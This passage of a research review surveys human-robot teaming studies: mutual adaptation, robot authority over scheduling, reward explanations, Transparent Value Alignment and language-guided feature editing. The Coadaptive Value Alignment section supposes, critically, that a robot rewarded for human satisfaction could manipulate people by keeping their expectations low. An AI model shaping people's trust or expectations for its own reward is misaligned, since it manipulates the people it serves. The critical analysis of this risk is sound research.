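The model also assumes that people respond only to recent events. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers limited the model's memory to one step, and in 23% of cases the person and robot kept switching plans at the same time. When a person returned to their original plan just after the robot had tried it, the robot wrongly concluded that the person was following its lead. A memory of three steps described people's behavior much better.

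### The table-carrying study

The main study ran online, with 69 participants in the analysis. They pressed buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. If a participant and the robot chose different directions, the table did not move. The researchers told participants that the table was already turned slightly toward the worse position, to encourage them to prefer it, and kept only those who did prefer it. One group worked with the mutually adapting robot, another cross-trained with the robot, and a third worked with a robot that always insisted on the better plan.

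In the mutual adaptation group, 57% of people ended up with the better plan, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). The comparison included 46 people, so these percentages correspond to 13 of 23 and 6 of 23. The standard correction for small samples would raise the p-value to about 0.07, so the evidence for this large difference is modest.

Participants rated the robot's performance, intelligence and trustworthiness, and the collaboration, no worse than after cross-training, with a drop of up to half a point on a five-point scale counted as no worse. They also trusted the mutually adapting robot more than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048), though they were not significantly more satisfied. One participant called the insistent robot "stubborn", while some who had refused to change their plan said the adapting robot understood which way they wanted to go.

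The comparison is a little unfair to cross-training, which is designed to learn a person's preference and has no means of changing it. A cross-trained robot that helped its partner turn the table the wrong way had done what its designers intended. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge two other points in its favor. Cross-training needs only a starting reward function, which it then revises, whereas their own method needs a list of possible plans and a ranking of their quality. The fluency gains from cross-training also came from work with a real robot, and the online study had no comparable measurements.

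The need for a ranking is the more serious limitation. The researchers decided in advance that one plan was better, and the experiment did not test whether it led to fewer collisions or a faster exit. If the designer's ranking is wrong, the method will steer cooperative people toward a worse plan, and the most trusting partners will be the easiest to mislead. The robot also gave no reason for its choice. Several people who went along with it made up their own reasons, such as "maybe the robot could not move backwards". They changed their behavior without learning the fact about the robot's sensors that justified the change.

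### Who should assign the work

Under mutual adaptation, a person who refuses to adapt makes the final decision. In a factory, a manager could instead give the robot formal authority over who does what. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, including Shah, tested this in two experiments, described in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015). Gombolay and colleagues had already reported the first experiment in 2014. The researchers expected people to be happiest with partial control.

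Each of 24 participants worked in a team with a PR2 robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to fetch and assemble eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could only fetch. Participants did the job three times, in varying order. In one trial they assigned all the work, in another they chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in the third the robot assigned everything. In all three, the robot's scheduling software decided the order of the tasks. The average times were as follows:

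| Who assigned the work | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Shared | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Person | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Teams were significantly faster on both measures when the robot had full control. Compared with leaving everything to the person, robot control saved 347 seconds, of which 285 came from sparing the person the slow paperwork of scheduling and 62 from faster assembly. Participants were new to this scheduling task and did it only once, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

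Participants preferred the fastest arrangement, in which the robot assigned all the work. They said they would be more willing to work with the robot again under that arrangement than if they shared the assigning or did it themselves (p < 0.001 for both), and no question showed a preference for sharing over full robot control. One person described planning for three workers as "a headache", but another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

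Gombolay and colleagues suggest that fluency may matter more to satisfaction than authority does. Their data give this little direct support, because satisfaction did not correlate significantly with human idle time (r = 0.125, p = 0.367). Waiting less did not reliably make people happier in the Chaski study either. Participants may have liked handing over the schedule because scheduling was tedious or because they wanted to give up control. An experiment that gave them a quick, easy scheduling tool would help to separate these explanations.

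In the second experiment, a person replaced the robot as co-leader and worked at the same slow pace of 120 seconds per fetch. This co-leader pretended to write the schedules, which the same software produced. Teams were again faster when the co-leader assigned the work, but the amount of authority significantly affected people's answers to only two questions, about the team's performance and its speed. Participants felt more strongly than those who had worked with the robot that their co-leader liked and appreciated them, and that they and their co-leader trusted and respected each other.

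When choosing their own tasks, participants also took on about 12% more work than the software would have given them if their co-leader was the robot, and about 11% less if it was the human. The two co-leaders were equally slow, so speed can't explain the difference. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take, and more so when their teammate is a robot.

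The researchers also conclude that more authority raises a robot's perceived value more than it raises a person's. The analysis behind this claim is weak because it compares how much each participant's ratings varied across the three trials, regardless of whether they rose or fell. It also pairs every participant from one experiment with every participant from the other and treats the pairs as independent, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

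The researchers' recommendation to give robots as much autonomy as possible goes further than the experiments support. The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes on the task and were not at risk of losing a job to a robot. The researchers call for studies with factory workers over longer periods.

Someone managing several robots has to keep each one informed about the others, as well as schedule their work. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues at Tufts University (2020) tested robots that shared this information themselves. Participants in a virtual spacecraft plotted landmarks on a map while directing two simulated robots that repaired damaged tubes. In one group the robots shared a single store of knowledge, while in the other they had separate stores and relied on the participant to pass on information, which people seldom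 did. Teams with shared knowledge repaired 54% of the damaged tubes, compared with 35% for the other group, and participants placed 81% of the landmarks correctly, compared with 63%. Repair time, workload and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly between the groups.

Gervits and colleagues present this as the first empirical support for the idea that shared mental models improve teams of people and artificial agents. But the robots shared their model with each other, and it did not include what the person knew or believed. The analysis covered 26 of the 36 people recruited. The researchers excluded eight of the other ten for very low scores on the measures they were testing, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

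## From matching expectations to explaining the robot's goals, 2020 to 2026

The mutually adapting robot never told people why its plan was better. Meanwhile, Shah's group was working on robots that could explain themselves. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah start from the view that teamwork depends on shared expectations, and point out that people and robots are unlikely to have a common language for their intentions, plans or justifications.

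The problem grows when robots leave the laboratory, because passers-by have had no briefing or practice. In their 2020 book *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, Shah and Laura Major, chief technology officer of the self-driving car company Motional, ask designers to rethink how working robots fit into society. According to SciTechDaily, they also want designers to consider how society could adapt to the robots.

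### Value alignment as a teaching problem

By 2021 Shah was describing her subject as value alignment, or getting a machine to pursue the goals a person actually has. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), she and her doctoral student Lindsay Sanneman treat it as a kind of teaching, in which the robot tries to infer a person's true reward function by interacting with them. The rotation phase of cross-training was an early way to do this, since people showed the robot which actions to value. Sanneman and Shah also wanted the robot to show people what it had inferred, so that they could see its mistakes and choose lessons to correct them. The team should then improve sooner.

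This is a modest sense of "values". McKinlay (2025), who finds the published definitions of value alignment diverse and often shallow, cites Sanneman as an example of the view that it should focus on coordinating objective functions. For a robot on a factory floor, the values in question might be how much delay to accept in order to keep its distance from people. The advantage of the narrow sense is that researchers can write the values down and check them:

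R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each feature φ measures something about the state s, such as the distance to the nearest person, and its weight w sets how much that matters.

A robot can explain such a function in two ways. A feature-space explanation describes the features and their weights. A policy-space explanation describes the resulting behavior, for example by showing what the robot would do from several starting points. Sanneman and Shah also proposed four tests of whether a person has understood, and their later work defines two measures exactly.

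Feature ranking takes each pair of features and asks which has the larger weight, ignoring plus and minus signs. The score is the number of these rankings that the person and the true function share, divided by the number of distinct rankings in the two sets combined. Best demonstration asks the person to carry out the task as well as they can under the reward function they have understood, and scores the attempt as

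1 − [R(best possible) − R(attempt)] / [R(best possible) − R(worst possible)]

where R is the total reward under the true function. Researchers can use both measures in either direction, to find out how well a person has understood a robot's reward function or how well a robot has learned a person's.

### The right route for the wrong reason

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk. The left route is 4 units long and passes over a laptop, while the right route is 6 units long and clear. The owner demonstrates the right route to avoid the laptop, but the robot learns to avoid the left side of the desk, which explains the demonstration equally well.

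| | Owner's weight | Weight the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of distance | −1 | −1 |
| Passing over the laptop | −10 | 0 |
| Using the left side | 0 | −10 |

Both functions give the left-hand route −14 and the right-hand route −6. The robot goes right, as the owner wants, and scores a perfect 1 on best demonstration. The owner would not discover the mistake by watching the robot or seeing a policy-space explanation with the laptop in its usual place, but would see it at once in a list of the robot's weights. The feature ranking score is 0 because the two functions put every pair of features in the opposite order.

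If someone moves the laptop to the right, the owner's function gives −4 for going left and −16 for going right. The robot's function still gives −14 and −6, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop, and its best demonstration score drops from 1 to 0. An owner who had seen the weights would have known that the robot needed a demonstration with the laptop on the other side. The similarity score in the cross-training experiment compared actions too, so it did not show what the robot would do if the task changed.

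### Transparent Value Alignment

Sanneman and Shah (2023) named this two-way process in *Transparent Value Alignment*. The person teaches the robot, the robot explains what it has learned, and the explanation guides what the person teaches next. Sanneman (2023) developed the idea in a doctoral thesis with the same main title, under Shah's supervision.

People often can't state their own reward function, and Sanneman acknowledges that even experts struggle to list their objectives completely and in a form a robot can use. She therefore proposed four measures of alignment for cases where researchers have no direct access to the true function, and tested them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components: feature alignment, which is how similar the human's and robot's features and weights are, and policy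 alignment, which is how similar their resulting behavior is. A designer needs both. On the original desk, for example, the coffee robot has full policy alignment even though its feature ranking is completely wrong.

Sanneman's main experiments compared many kinds of explanation at different levels of difficulty, which she set by varying the number of features in the reward function, the number of tasks a person had to do while receiving the explanation, and the number of robots or other agents sharing the work. The first of these comparisons appeared in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). With more features, people reported more workload and understood less. Telling them the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of it increased their workload. Abstractions, which group related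 features under one heading such as "fragile objects", were the next most effective, and in the complex settings they came with lower workload and better ratings.

The coffee robot's owner could easily spot a wrong weight in a list of three but might miss one in a list of thirty. An abstraction shortens the list by grouping weights, but a group can hide the error. Sanneman found that the right grouping depended on the task and the user. People also gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents. She suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few with complicated ones.

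### Measuring a good summary

In a follow-up study, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023), Sanneman, Tucker and Shah quantified the trade-off between understanding and workload. They used a mathematical method that automatically groups items into a summary, keeping as much useful information as possible for a given level of detail. They measured the level of detail, or complexity, in bits, and distortion as the average squared error when someone predicts the true rewards from the summary.

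Take four squares on a map with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8:

| Summary | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| The two high squares, the two low squares | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 0.8 with −0.6, 0.6 with −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.49 |

The last two summaries are equally detailed, but the last one is uninformative. The researchers included some poor groupings like it so they could vary distortion separately from complexity.

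Fifty-one people took part online, and the analysis covered 45 of them. Each saw summaries of two five-by-five grids of rewards. On one grid the rewards fell steadily with distance from a single square, and on the other they were random. Participants ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The correlations were as follows:

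| | Random grid | Steady grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

The very strong link between distortion and feature ranking results partly from the experiment's design, because someone who reads a misleading map correctly will still rank the features wrongly. The weaker link between distortion and best demonstration is more informative, since participants had to turn what they read into a plan. That link disappeared in a second experiment, where rewards depended on color and the summaries were harder to read. Sanneman and colleagues conclude that designers need to take care with how they display an abstraction as well as how they compute it.

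These participants read explanations but never taught a robot. The 2022 comparison also measured understanding and workload. The experiments support the claim that a good explanation helps people understand a reward function, but they don't test the claim behind Transparent Value Alignment that people who understand the robot's mistakes will correct them faster.

### Getting to know an AI teammate

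A later experiment by another group suggests that understanding a teammate does not automatically improve results. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people search a map alongside a software-controlled aircraft. The team earned points for identifying targets and enemy weapons, and identifying a weapon required flying within its range. Twenty participants first read a six-page description of how the software made decisions, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 had neither.

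The groups that prepared by reading or practice were quicker than the unprepared group to give the dangerous work to the software's aircraft, which could take more damage. But average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 after reading, 1,295 after practice and 1,275 with no preparation. On a three-question quiz about what the software would do, the prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the unprepared group 1.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who had read tended to settle on a cautious strategy that kept them from the highest scores, while those who had practiced were more willing to experiment but reported more effort and frustration. Most participants found the formulas behind the software's priorities too complex to use during play, which fits Sanneman's finding that complete information has a drawback.

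Bowers and colleagues cite the Marks experiments on cross-training in human teams but none of Shah's work. Their practice round did not involve swapping roles, so the study doesn't test her method. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, a research agenda based on a review of the field, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that teams of people and AI need "role fluidity", meaning flexible and interchangeable roles, alongside clear assignments and shared mental models. This is close to the thinking behind cross-training, but the review offers no new evidence on whether swapping roles helps.

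### Two meanings of two-way alignment

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, presented at a conference on multi-agent systems, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) objected that the dominant methods of value alignment pass information only from the person to the machine. Shah and Sanneman had made two-way communication central three years earlier, but the paper does not cite them. A team led by Yuan (2022) had also used two-way communication, in a system that inferred people's values from their feedback and explained its own decisions in return. The team reported that people and robots could reach mutual understanding in real time during a complex cooperative task.

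Tsoi and colleagues propose an alternative to explanation, in which the robot would estimate its partner's trust, expectations and satisfaction, and choose actions partly to change them. For example, it might slow down to win back someone's trust. Its reward would have one part for the task and another for the person's satisfaction.

Satisfaction depends on what a person expected, which creates a risk. The researchers suggest that a robot "might aim to exceed low expectations to generate positive surprise", but a robot with that incentive could also benefit from keeping expectations low. They accept that any ability to influence people for good is also an ability to manipulate them. They propose modeling the influence openly so that designers can limit it, for instance by capping how fast a robot may change someone's trust, but they have not yet built such limits. In their preliminary study,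 observers could usually tell whether a driver was steering a four-legged robot competently or deliberately badly (a correlation of 0.69). This shows, unsurprisingly, that a robot's behavior affects how people judge it, but the study did not test the proposed method.

Transparent Value Alignment carries less of this risk because it is meant to give people accurate information about the robot. Some risk would remain, since someone still chooses what goes into a simplified explanation.

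### Correcting a robot in words

Robots can now also learn what matters from ordinary speech or typing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from Andreea Bobu's group at MIT and a colleague at New York University, starts from the problem in the coffee example, that a demonstration shows a robot how to behave but not why. The group's system, FLEX, uses a person's words to choose the features and demonstrations to set their weights. When someone types a correction, a language model edits the robot's features in three steps:

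1. It adds a feature if the existing ones don't cover the correction, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It looks for a broader intention and widens the features to match, for example from "laptop" to "electronics".
3. It removes features that now seem irrelevant.

In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, Chu (2026) describes a robot that, after the correction "Don't spill on the laptop!", also steers around a nearby phone that nobody has mentioned.

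The researchers scored the resulting behavior from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. FLEX scored 0.99 in a simulated navigation task that required all three kinds of edit, while ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, scored 0.69. Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm over five rounds with each of three systems. They rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences.

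Of the recent work outside Shah's group, FLEX is the most directly connected to her research. She co-authored ALGAE, and FLEX cites at least three more of her papers, including one on removing irrelevant features. Those papers concern how robots represent a task, so the comparison with ALGAE tests her recent work on features, not cross-training or Transparent Value Alignment.

FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Cross-training was meant to teach a robot personal preferences. The user study could not show how serious this weakness is, because the researchers told participants which preference to teach.

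Participants decided what to correct by comparing the robot's planned movement with the desired one. If the laptop had stayed in its original place, they would have seen nothing to correct in the coffee robot's movement. FLEX gives its features readable names, so a robot could show its user the list. An experiment could test whether explanations make people better teachers, as Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021, by showing some people that list and others only the movement.
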